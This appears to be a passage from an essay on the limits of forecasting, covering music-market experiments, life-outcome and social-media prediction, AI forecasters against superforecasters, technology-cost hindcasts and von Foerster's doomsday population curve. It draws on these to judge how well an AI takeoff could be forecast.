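Salganik and Watts also estimated how much perfect market research would have helped. In the second experiment, forecasting an equal share for every song gave a total error of 0.77, on a scale that runs up to 2. Using each song's share in the independent group as the forecast cut the error by 16%, to 0.65. This probably understates what a good forecaster could do, because popular songs took much larger shares in the worlds than in the independent group, and a forecaster who knew that could have adjusted for it. But some error would have remained, because nobody could have forecast the differences between the worlds before the first download.

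### Winners and distributions

Different songs became the most popular in different worlds, but the worlds of the second experiment had similar levels of inequality. Someone who had seen only one of those worlds could have forecast the Gini coefficient of any other to within 0.11.

Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with the ranked list and 2,930 participants who were older and more international. Inequality was about the same as before, but the order of the songs changed, and their average ranks in the two experiments correlated at only 0.52. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Shares from a world in one experiment were nearly useless for forecasting shares in the other, cutting the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the other.

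Distributions are not always easier to forecast than winners. When the second experiment changed how participants saw each other's choices, the typical Gini coefficient rose from about 0.34 to 0.50, but the songs' average ranks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93). Salganik and Watts relate this to the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's point that some changes to a social system alter the distribution of outcomes but not relative positions, while others do the reverse. The songs' order did change when the audience changed.

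### Predicting lives and posts

Researchers cannot rerun people's lives, so they test how well life outcomes can be predicted from good data. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues held a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, using data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

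The organisers scored the entries by R², which is 0 for a forecast no better than giving everyone the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best of 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if everyone were given the average, since √0.8 is about 0.89. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well. Three of the variables described the mother at the time of birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9.

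A contest of this type can only give a lower bound on predictability. The 160 inaccurate entries don't prove that grades are unpredictable, because every team may have missed something. For each outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. This suggests that the data limited the teams more than their skill did, though teams with similar training can also make similar mistakes.

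To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divided them into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who are identical on every recorded variable. Learning error is the gap between the forecast and the true average for such people. The researchers then interviewed 40 of the families. One girl, whom they call Bella, began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly. A boy they call Charles had a grade average of 1.75 when the best model had predicted 3.15. That term he had attended an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Both events came after age 9, so they could not appear in any of the 12,942 variables.

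Error is therefore irreducible only for a given set of variables. Adding variables reduces this error because fewer people look identical in the data. But the model also has more relationships to estimate, so the learning error may rise unless the number of families grows too.

Social media offer far more cases to study. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues used 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015 to try to predict how many times people would share a link. They fitted their models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Models that used only the content of a post stayed well below an R² of 0.05. Models that included the average number of shares for the same user's earlier posts reached 0.42, and 0.48 for posts with complete data. That average alone predicted sharing almost as well as all the variables together.

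To estimate how much of the remaining error was due to chance, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion chains of sharing on an artificial network of 7 million users. As in the song market, they could repeat the same starting conditions, here by launching the same post from the same user many times. Each post had an infectiousness, defined as the average number of people each sharer passed it to. When all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions could reach an R² of 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% between posts, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew each post's exact infectiousness, probably because more infectious posts have larger and more variable outcomes. Imperfect knowledge lowered R² further. In one setting, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in estimating infectiousness rose from 20%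 to 30%.

These ceilings depend on the simulated network, which leaves out the clustering of friendships and the limits of people's attention. They also apply only to forecasts made before the first share. Forecasters do much better when they can use early results, for instance by predicting a film's total revenue from its opening weekend. Someone who saw a takeoff begin would have a similar advantage, though perhaps not much time to use it.

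### Forecasting national averages

Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model that explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts, but the average size it predicted matched the actual average almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.98). Accidents that affect posts separately cancel out in an average, so one might expect the average behaviour of a whole country to be quite easy to forecast.

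Social scientists found it difficult to forecast societal change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments on 12 monthly series for the United States, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams received data from January 2017 onwards and forecast the next twelve months. In November, 120 teams forecast the next six months. The organisers compared the forecasts with three mechanical rules: the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which adds randomly chosen past changes to the latest value.

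In the first tournament, the teams were reliably more accurate than all three rules in only one of the 12 series, which measured explicit bias about gender and careers. Overall, they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public. In the second tournament, they beat all three rules in five series, but their errors on polarisation were about twice those of the straight-line rule.

The pandemic accounts for part of this, because a national average cancels out events that affect people separately but not one that affects everyone at once. In the first tournament, errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, the opposite of what would happen if accuracy declined the further ahead teams forecast. Many series had moved abruptly and then drifted back. More data on the pandemic also helped. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average error for November 2020 to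 April 2021 was 2.54 for forecasts made in May and 1.99 for those made in the autumn (a score of 1 matches a one-month random walk on the earlier data).

Teams that used past data did better than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. A team's confidence had no relation to its accuracy.

### Which laboratory, and how fast the field moves

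Predicting which AI laboratory or method will lead is like predicting which song will win, while predicting how fast the field will move is like predicting total downloads. The comparison works best where rivals can replace each other. In the second song experiment, people in the eight worlds downloaded an average of 1.4 songs each and people in the independent group 1.5, although the downloads were spread very differently over the songs. If one song failed to catch on, others took its place, with little effect on the total. Similarly, if several laboratories are close to the same improvement, which one gets there first may hardly affect the pace of the field. In that case, a forecaster's failure to pick the winner would not be evidence against their estimate of the pace.

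A discovery about how to do research can change the pace of the whole field, whereas a hit song doesn't make the next song easier to write.

Averaging also fails if a few contributions dominate. Suppose progress is the sum of 10,000 independent contributions of equal size, each uncertain by 100%. The percentage uncertainty of the total falls with the square root of the number of contributions, so it is only 1%. But if a single contribution makes up half of the total, the total is uncertain by about 50%, no matter how many small ones there are. So before relying on the smoothness of a trend in AI, a forecaster would want to know how concentrated past progress was. Even if it was spread over many contributions, the effect of a feedback loop that accelerated every laboratory's research at once would not average out, just as the effect of the pandemic did not in the social scientists' series.

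### AI forecasters and the ceilings

If low accuracy is partly due to a lack of skill, better forecasters should be able to raise it. Researchers can now test this with AI systems, because these have improved quickly and match the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions.

AI forecasting systems are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that matched them on questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. Those questions had already been resolved, and in such tests information about the answers can leak into a system's search results. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark's live leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

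The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer 2026 lead could easily be due to chance. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgement the following year, while a bot was leading Metaculus's summer cup (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

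The earlier AI systems therefore scored badly because they lacked skill, and the questions were more predictable than their results suggested. Unaided humans also had room to improve. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant raised accuracy by 24 to 28%.

It is harder to tell whether anyone has now reached a ceiling. AI systems might level off near the best humans because both are close to the limit, or because the systems take much of their information from human forecasts. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the systems have access to the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests, and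 that 442 had done worse.

Forecasters may be able to beat the market price, however. In its reply, *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, maintains that its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on US interest-rate decisions, while an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* only matched it. The company also objects that ForecastBench's human scores date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself acknowledges that the age of the human scores is a weakness.

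In the song experiment, even the most skilled forecaster still can't predict, before the first download, how worlds that start out the same will differ. But the Fragile Families contest established only the best score so far, and a better method might raise it.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. Many of the important questions about takeoff are conditional and concern events years away, so doing well on questions that resolve within months is only weak evidence that a forecaster can answer them.

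## Forecasts of technology costs tested on past data

Coal prices, after allowing for inflation, have shown no lasting rise or fall in a century and a half, although the highest were about three times the lowest. US nuclear power has become two or three times more expensive since its early years. Solar panels have become much cheaper. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. A sceptic might ask how anyone knows that coal won't become cheap over the next twenty years while solar gets more expensive again.

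*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) answers sceptics of technological forecasting with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only data up to some past date and then checked against later data. For example, someone with prices for 1960 to 1980 can use those up to 1966 to forecast every later year, record the errors, then add the 1967 price and repeat. Doing this for dozens of technologies gives thousands of errors, enough to show how large they typically are at each forecast horizon and whether a forecaster could have stated their size in advance. The method therefore gives a numerical answer to whether technology is predictable, at least for unit costs.

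### Moore's law, Wright's law and a near tie

Moore's law, in the general form these researchers use, says that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplane production, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made (cumulative production) doubles. Wright's law therefore ties progress to production rather than to time, and the usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

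Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four others on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. One of the four other laws related cost to annual production alone, which would be right if only economies of scale mattered. Another was Wright's law with a one-year delay, and the other two each combined two causes.

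Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. The law based on annual production did worse at short horizons. A law that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. This is an example of overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits accidents of the past that don't recur. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

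The researcher Devendra Sahal had worked out the reason for this near tie in 1979. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year. Moore's law describes the same pattern, a constant percentage fall each year. In almost all of the 62 series, production grew roughly exponentially, so the two laws made nearly the same forecasts.

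Wright's law and Moore's law have different implications for policy. If Wright's law describes a cause, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law it can only wait for the cost to fall. But causation also runs the other way, because people buy more when prices fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, cite a study of the Second World War in which extra demand appeared to lower costs, although a simple time trend predicted costs about as well. They regard the choice between the laws as an open question that will matter once solar and wind power stop growing exponentially.

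The same ambiguity affects forecasts of takeoff, which depend on how progress responds when research effort suddenly rises. Wright's law could describe this response, with production standing in for effort, but the data supporting it come mostly from periods when effort rose smoothly, so they can't show what a sudden increase would do.

### A random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through past costs and forecast that future costs would lie on it. Farmer and Lafond instead start each forecast from the latest cost. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, their basic model is:

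change in y over one year = μ + a random shock

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks have a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

The two methods differ in whether they treat a price shock as temporary or permanent. Suppose a shortage of materials raises a price by 20% this year. With the trend line, a forecaster expects the price to return to the line. In the random walk, the price resumes its usual rate of decline from the new, higher level, and later shocks add to this one. The variances of independent shocks add up, so if each year's shock has a variance of K², the accumulated shocks have a variance of K²τ after τ years.

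The forecaster also doesn't know μ exactly. An estimate from m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. An error in μ repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. Adding the two parts gives:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks and ignorance of the true trend contribute equally to forecast error when the forecast horizon is as long as the record of past data. Over longer horizons, ignorance of the trend contributes more.

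If the logarithm of a technology's cost has fallen by an average of 0.1 a year over 15 yearly changes, with a standard deviation of K = 0.15, the central forecast for ten years ahead is e⁻¹, or 37% of today's cost. The variance of the forecast error is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/15) = 0.375, so its standard deviation is 0.61. If the errors are normal, the 95% range runs from about 11% to 122% of today's cost, and there is about a 5% chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does now. If the forecaster knew the true average rate of decline, the range would be 15% to 93%.

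The same formula shows why dates are harder to forecast than costs. In the central forecast, the cost falls to 37% of its present level in ten years. But there is a 10% chance that it will be that low after five years, and a 10% chance that it will still be higher after 26. Because the cost falls so slowly, a modest error in the rate of decline becomes a large error in the date.

Dates are easier to forecast when the trend is steep compared with the noise. Farmer and Lafond's transistor data cover 38 years, in which the logarithm of the cost fell by 0.50 a year, with K = 0.24. For a hundredfold fall in cost, the formula gives a central estimate of about 9 years and an 80% range of roughly 7 to 12. Position (c), that smooth trends make even dates forecastable, is therefore fairly reasonable for transistor costs. It is much weaker for most other technologies in the data, and the transistor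 result doesn't apply to events that depend on more than cheap hardware.

### How well the error ranges held up

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. Using only six years of data for each forecast let them make 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. They divided each forecast's error by K and by the growth factor the formula predicts for that horizon. If the model is right, the scaled errors for forecasts of a slowly improving chemical two years ahead and of computer memory fifteen years ahead should follow the same bell-shaped curve.

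The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was roughly twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's shock to carry over partly into the next. Such shocks cancel out less than independent ones. They extended the model with a parameter θ, the fraction of each shock that carries over. With θ = 0.63, the model reproduced the actual errors well at almost every horizon. In the worked example, this value widens the 95% range to about 7% to 183% and raises the chance of a higher cost after ten years from 5% to 11%.

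This is good evidence, but Farmer and Lafond chose the value of θ because it matched the errors, so the accuracy of the ranges' average width is not independent evidence. When they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, which made the ranges too narrow. However, the errors also grew as predicted across twenty horizons and had the predicted distribution, and choosing one number could not have guaranteed either result.

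Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record used for each forecast to 16 years, about as much as expected if each technology's drift were constant. This suggests that the trends were fairly stable, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if trends had changed often. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this.

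Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable in absolute terms. K, the typical size of a yearly shock, was roughly 0.02 plus about three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. The logarithm of the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year, the fastest rate in the data, and its K was 0.83. A shock of that size changes the cost by a factor of more than two in a single year.

There is less independent evidence on this subject than the number of papers suggests. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, derived error ranges for Wright's law and found that they worked reasonably well on 51 products. But this paper, Farmer and Lafond's and that of Nagy and colleagues use heavily overlapping data, and Farmer is an author of all three. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of this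 work at a single Oxford institute. The hindcasts of Wright's law also used actual later production figures. They therefore tested conditional forecasts of what a technology would cost at a given amount of production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond also used solar module prices up to 2013 to forecast future prices. For 2025, their equations give a central price of about $0.25 per watt in 2013 dollars and a 95% range of $0.05 to $1.23.

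In November 2025, the benchmark price for solar modules exported from China was $0.088 per watt, or roughly $0.065 in 2013 dollars (pv magazine, 2025). This was within the forecast range but near the bottom, and the forecast gave only about a 5% chance of a price that low. Without the allowance for autocorrelation, the range would have been about $0.075 to $0.81, and the actual price would have been below it.

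The benchmark reached $0.115 in January as traders reacted to the removal of Chinese export rebates and higher solar cell prices, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). Between November and January, the price rose by about as much as it would fall in two to three years of average progress. The random walk cannot predict a change in tax rules, but it includes shocks of this size. In August the benchmark was $0.108, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices rise on upstream cost pressure* (2026).

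The result of the test also depends on which market's prices are used. Buyers in the United States paid about $0.34 per watt in early 2026, including delivery and import duties, which S&P Global (2026) puts at roughly three times the Chinese and European prices. The US price is about $0.25 in 2013 dollars, very close to the central forecast. No single series continues the one Farmer and Lafond used. The long-run series in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources and switches in 2010 to prices for modules sold in Europe.

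The range from $0.05 to $1.23 was wide but still informative, because it implied only about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. An investor could use the forecast to calculate the odds that, by a given year, solar would become cheaper than a technology that is not improving.

Farmer and Lafond did less well when they simply extrapolated solar production, for which they had no tested error range. They wrote that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if the growth trend continued, but its share is still far below that. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Growth in market share must eventually slow because a share can't exceed 100%, while a cost can keep halving for much longer.

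### Statistical models against experts

The main alternative to extrapolation is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask experts for estimates, usually with a range of uncertainty. Experts know about factories under construction and designs still in the laboratory, which don't appear in a price series. But they may share the same information, follow each other's estimates or stand to gain from a particular answer. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

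In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared earlier expert forecasts of what energy technologies would cost in 2019 with forecasts from statistical models that used only earlier data. The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Both methods, however, underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. This shared error is a reason not to treat the ranges as guarantees, since a policy or market shift that affects a whole sector can make many forecasts wrong in the same direction.

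More detailed models have not always done better. Integrated assessment models combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relies on them heavily. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, their past projections greatly overestimated the cost of renewables, while extrapolations from past costs did quite well. In about 570 more recent scenarios from 13 such models, 85% of the projected solar costs are above Baumgärtner and Farmer's central forecast. Much of that gap comes from outdated starting prices, and most of the scenarios agreed with the forecast once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected them.

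Experts may still have something to add, because the comparisons concern technologies that already had a price history, where statistical models have their greatest advantage. A technology that nobody has sold yet has no price series to extrapolate.

### How often trends break or jump

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a trend. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their data. They didn't model breaks separately, but their hindcasts include the errors that breaks caused, so the fitted ranges allow for breaks of the usual size and frequency.

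The decline in a technology's total cost can also slow when the trend in each component stays the same. Baumgärtner and Farmer divided the investment cost of wind power into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more and more slowly towards a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Someone who extrapolated only the total cost would miss this slowdown. For solar power, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year. The researchers therefore expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and wind about $43.

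Sudden jumps forward matter more for takeoff. AI Impacts looked for them in nearly forty technological trends for its survey *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). It found ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and 53 other jumps that were smaller or less certain. AI Impacts looked mostly at trends in which people already suspected a jump, so these figures don't show how often jumps occur in technology generally. They do show that very large jumps are possible, though most of the trends examined had none that large.

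Many of the measures in that survey describe the best performance anyone had achieved, such as the longest flight or the most powerful explosive. Such records can jump when one new design succeeds, whereas an average cost reflects many producers. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied the best performance among about 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached. They counted a rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance.

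Most episodes of substantial advance (77.8%) lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total improvement. The method explains part of this concentration, because periods chosen for a large initial gain will tend to have smaller gains afterwards. The frontier is also a running record, so it can only stay level or rise. This objection applies less to the forecasting test. For 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found that adding information on the range of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers did not improve forecasts of the next advance beyond those based on the frontier's history alone.

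### Survivors, capabilities and self-improvement

These databases include only technologies that lasted long enough for somebody to record them. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, which excludes inventions that failed in the laboratory or sold for only a few years. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies but excluded 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity and crude oil. They based that decision on the complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The hindcasts therefore apply to technologies with an established record of getting cheaper, and provide little evidence about which new ones will get cheaper.

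These forecasts also concern costs, which are easier to compare over time than capabilities. A kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1980 as in 2020, but television sets improved, and Farmer and Lafond had no practical way to correct for that. There is no price for an ability that no machine has yet. Some researchers now extrapolate capabilities more directly, for example through the length of task that AI systems can complete, but those series cover far fewer years.

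The steady drift that the model assumes is only an approximation. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) examines six data series, five of them going back to the nineteenth century, and rejects a constant exponential rate in all six, finding that doubling times became shorter. Farmer and Lafond conclude from such studies that Moore's law may be reasonable only over periods of about 50 years or less.

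None of the technologies in the hindcasts did its own research. For decades computers have helped engineers design better chips, but people still chose the problems and did most of the work, and transistor costs stayed close enough to a steady trend for the formula to apply. If AI systems took over the research, the drift would depend on how good the systems already were. The error ranges are wide enough to include some acceleration. In the worked example, if the rate of decline doubled after five years, the cost after ten years would be 22% of today's, well inside the 95% range. If the rate instead rose tenfold, the cost would be 0.4% of today's, far below even the wider range that allows for autocorrelation. A forecaster using these methods could therefore mistake the start of a takeoff for ordinary noise, and would have no reason from the past data to expect the rest of it.

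## Long-run growth curves that point to infinity

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over almost two thousand years. The curve reached infinity around Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The costs of solar panels and transistors have fallen at fairly steady percentage rates, but population growth was super-exponential until the 1960s, meaning that its percentage rate kept rising. Population is therefore one of the few long records of the kind of acceleration people expect in a takeoff, and we can use it to check a forecast that assumed the acceleration would continue.

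### The doomsday equation

In most animal populations, growth slows as numbers rise, because more animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions against hunger and other hazards, and a larger population may form more effective ones. Growth then speeds up as the population, N, gets larger:

dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

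The solution is a curve close to a hyperbola:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here t is the date in years. The researchers found 24 population estimates and chose the constants that fitted them best: t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The typical gap between the estimates and the curve was about 7%.

Because k is so close to 1, the formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time, rather than equally long as in exponential growth, so infinitely many doublings fit in before late 2026. The total in the model therefore becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity, and the model must fail before then.

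In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) say the world population reached three billion in 1960, four billion in 1974, five billion in 1987 and six billion in 1999. The table compares these figures, and the population in 2025, with the formula's values for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula, per year |
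|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 3.6% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 72% |

For three decades the population was slightly above the curve. *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 article by Umpleby in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) interviews the historian Alan MacEachern, who says the curve began to fail around 1993.

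The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the total did. Between 1987 and 1999 the formula predicted growth of about 3% a year, but the actual rate was about 1.5%. The total was still close to the curve in 1993 because the population had been above it at the start of that period, and slower growth took years to close the gap. Someone who checked only the total would not have noticed the failure until more than twenty years after growth had peaked.

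### What von Foerster meant

The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs, and the fit had an error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula backwards to find when a lone "Adam" would have lived, and got 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began.

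Von Foerster and his colleagues were serious about population control. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population constant as a thermostat holds a temperature, and calculated that it would have to roughly halve the birth rate. In the same year, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show that a stationary model is hopeless for a system that regulates itself. The doomsday paper's subtitle also makes the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two millennia.

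That condition stopped holding almost immediately. Growth peaked in the 1960s, and the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). This decline is close to the cut that von Foerster and colleagues called for, but it came mostly from couples choosing to have fewer children, without any worldwide control mechanism.

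The fall in births was a structural break, and the data, which ended in the 1950s, showed no sign of it. The ± 5.50 years could not account for it either, because that range measures how precisely the estimates fix t₀ if the formula is true. The error ranges for technology costs were based on past breaks in dozens of series, but there is only one world population, and it had not yet had a break of this kind.

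Von Foerster and colleagues offered something like a hindcast. They calculated that, with their formula and the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking error shows only that the trend had lasted until von Foerster's time.

Biological limits on reproduction would have ended the trend soon afterwards in any case. Kenya's population growth, among the fastest on record, reached a little under 4% a year around 1980. The formula requires the whole world's population to grow at 4% a year by 2002 and faster after that. So even in 1960 a reader could have known that the curve would fail by about 2000, though not that falling birth rates would be the cause.

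### A hyperbola that began around 1700

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) repeated the fit with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, plotting 1/N rather than the population N against time. If N is a constant divided by the years left until the singularity, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero then, so any departure from hyperbolic growth is easy to see as a bend in the line.

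The line is straight only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially but very slowly, by a factor of 2.7 about every 2,800 years. It then grew faster than exponentially, but at a pace that would have led to only 0.8 billion people today. Around 1693 the speed of growth quadrupled. The line from then on points to a singularity in 2030, close to the 1960 result. Von Foerster's curve therefore described about three centuries well, but it also covered a much longer period in which growth followed a different pattern.

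Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. That fits a loop in which fuel supports more people, who then extract more fuel, but it would also fit a common cause, such as better technology, that raised both.

To model the slowdown after 2000, Yakovenko replaces the years remaining, t₀ − t, with √((t₀ − t)² + τ²). Far from t₀ this makes almost no difference. But the new expression can't fall below τ, whose fitted value is 32 years, so the population peaks instead of becoming infinite. His explanation is that society cannot keep changing on timescales shorter than a human life. In his equation, the time in which the population would grow by a factor of 2.7 never drops below 64 years.

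This explanation conflicts with the record, because the population had already grown faster than the supposed limit allows. Johansen and Sornette give a peak growth rate of 2.1% a year, around 1970, which corresponds to a time constant of about 48 years. Falling birth rates explain the slowdown better, and Yakovenko's equation contains no separate term for them.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the acceleration an economic explanation. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines two assumptions. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so a larger population, which has more ideas, makes technology improve faster for everyone. And as Malthus held, technology limits population, because people turn any gain in food into more children. If technology grows at a rate proportional to N, and N keeps pace with technology,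 then:

(growth rate of N) = g × N

This is the doomsday equation with k equal to 1.

DeLong (1998) gives world population estimates that can be used to check Kremer's equation. They are 50 million for 1000 BC, 170 million for the year 1, 265 million for 1000, 720 million for 1750, 1.2 billion for 1850, 1.8 billion for 1900 and 2.5 billion for 1950. If the equation held exactly, the yearly growth rate divided by the average population would always equal g. In percentage points per billion people, this ratio was about 1.1 for the last millennium BC, 0.2 for the first millennium AD, 0.5 for 1750 to 1850 and 0.3 for 1900 to 1950.

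A fivefold variation in g is tolerable in a law meant to cover a fiftyfold rise in population, and DeLong reports Kremer's finding as "roughly proportional". But the variation is far too large for dating a singularity. Starting from 2.5 billion people in 1950, population would become infinite in 2025 using the value of g for 1750 to 1850, and in about 2081 using the value for 1900 to 1950.

Kremer's other test doesn't depend on curve fitting. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, so societies in these regions could no longer exchange ideas. Kremer found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This supports the mechanism more directly than a smooth curve could, but there were only a handful of such societies, and the larger landmasses also had more kinds of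 plants and animals that people could domesticate.

### How far the data fix the date

Johansen and Sornette looked for singularities in population, world output and stock-market indices. Their equation raises the growing quantity to a power that can take any value above 1, and every such value makes the quantity reach infinity in finite time. They put the date of the singularity at 2052 ± 10 years for both population and the economy.

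Their own simpler fits show how loosely the data constrain the critical year. They fixed it at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three fits captured the acceleration. When they estimated the year from the data instead, they got 2078 for population and 2067 or 2068 for two American stock indices. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches. Adding such a pattern always improves the fit to past data, but it also increases the risk of overfitting.

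The agreement between population and output is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two series are partly the same data. The output figures came from DeLong, who had measured estimates of world income per person only from 1820 onward and had to infer earlier income largely from population growth.

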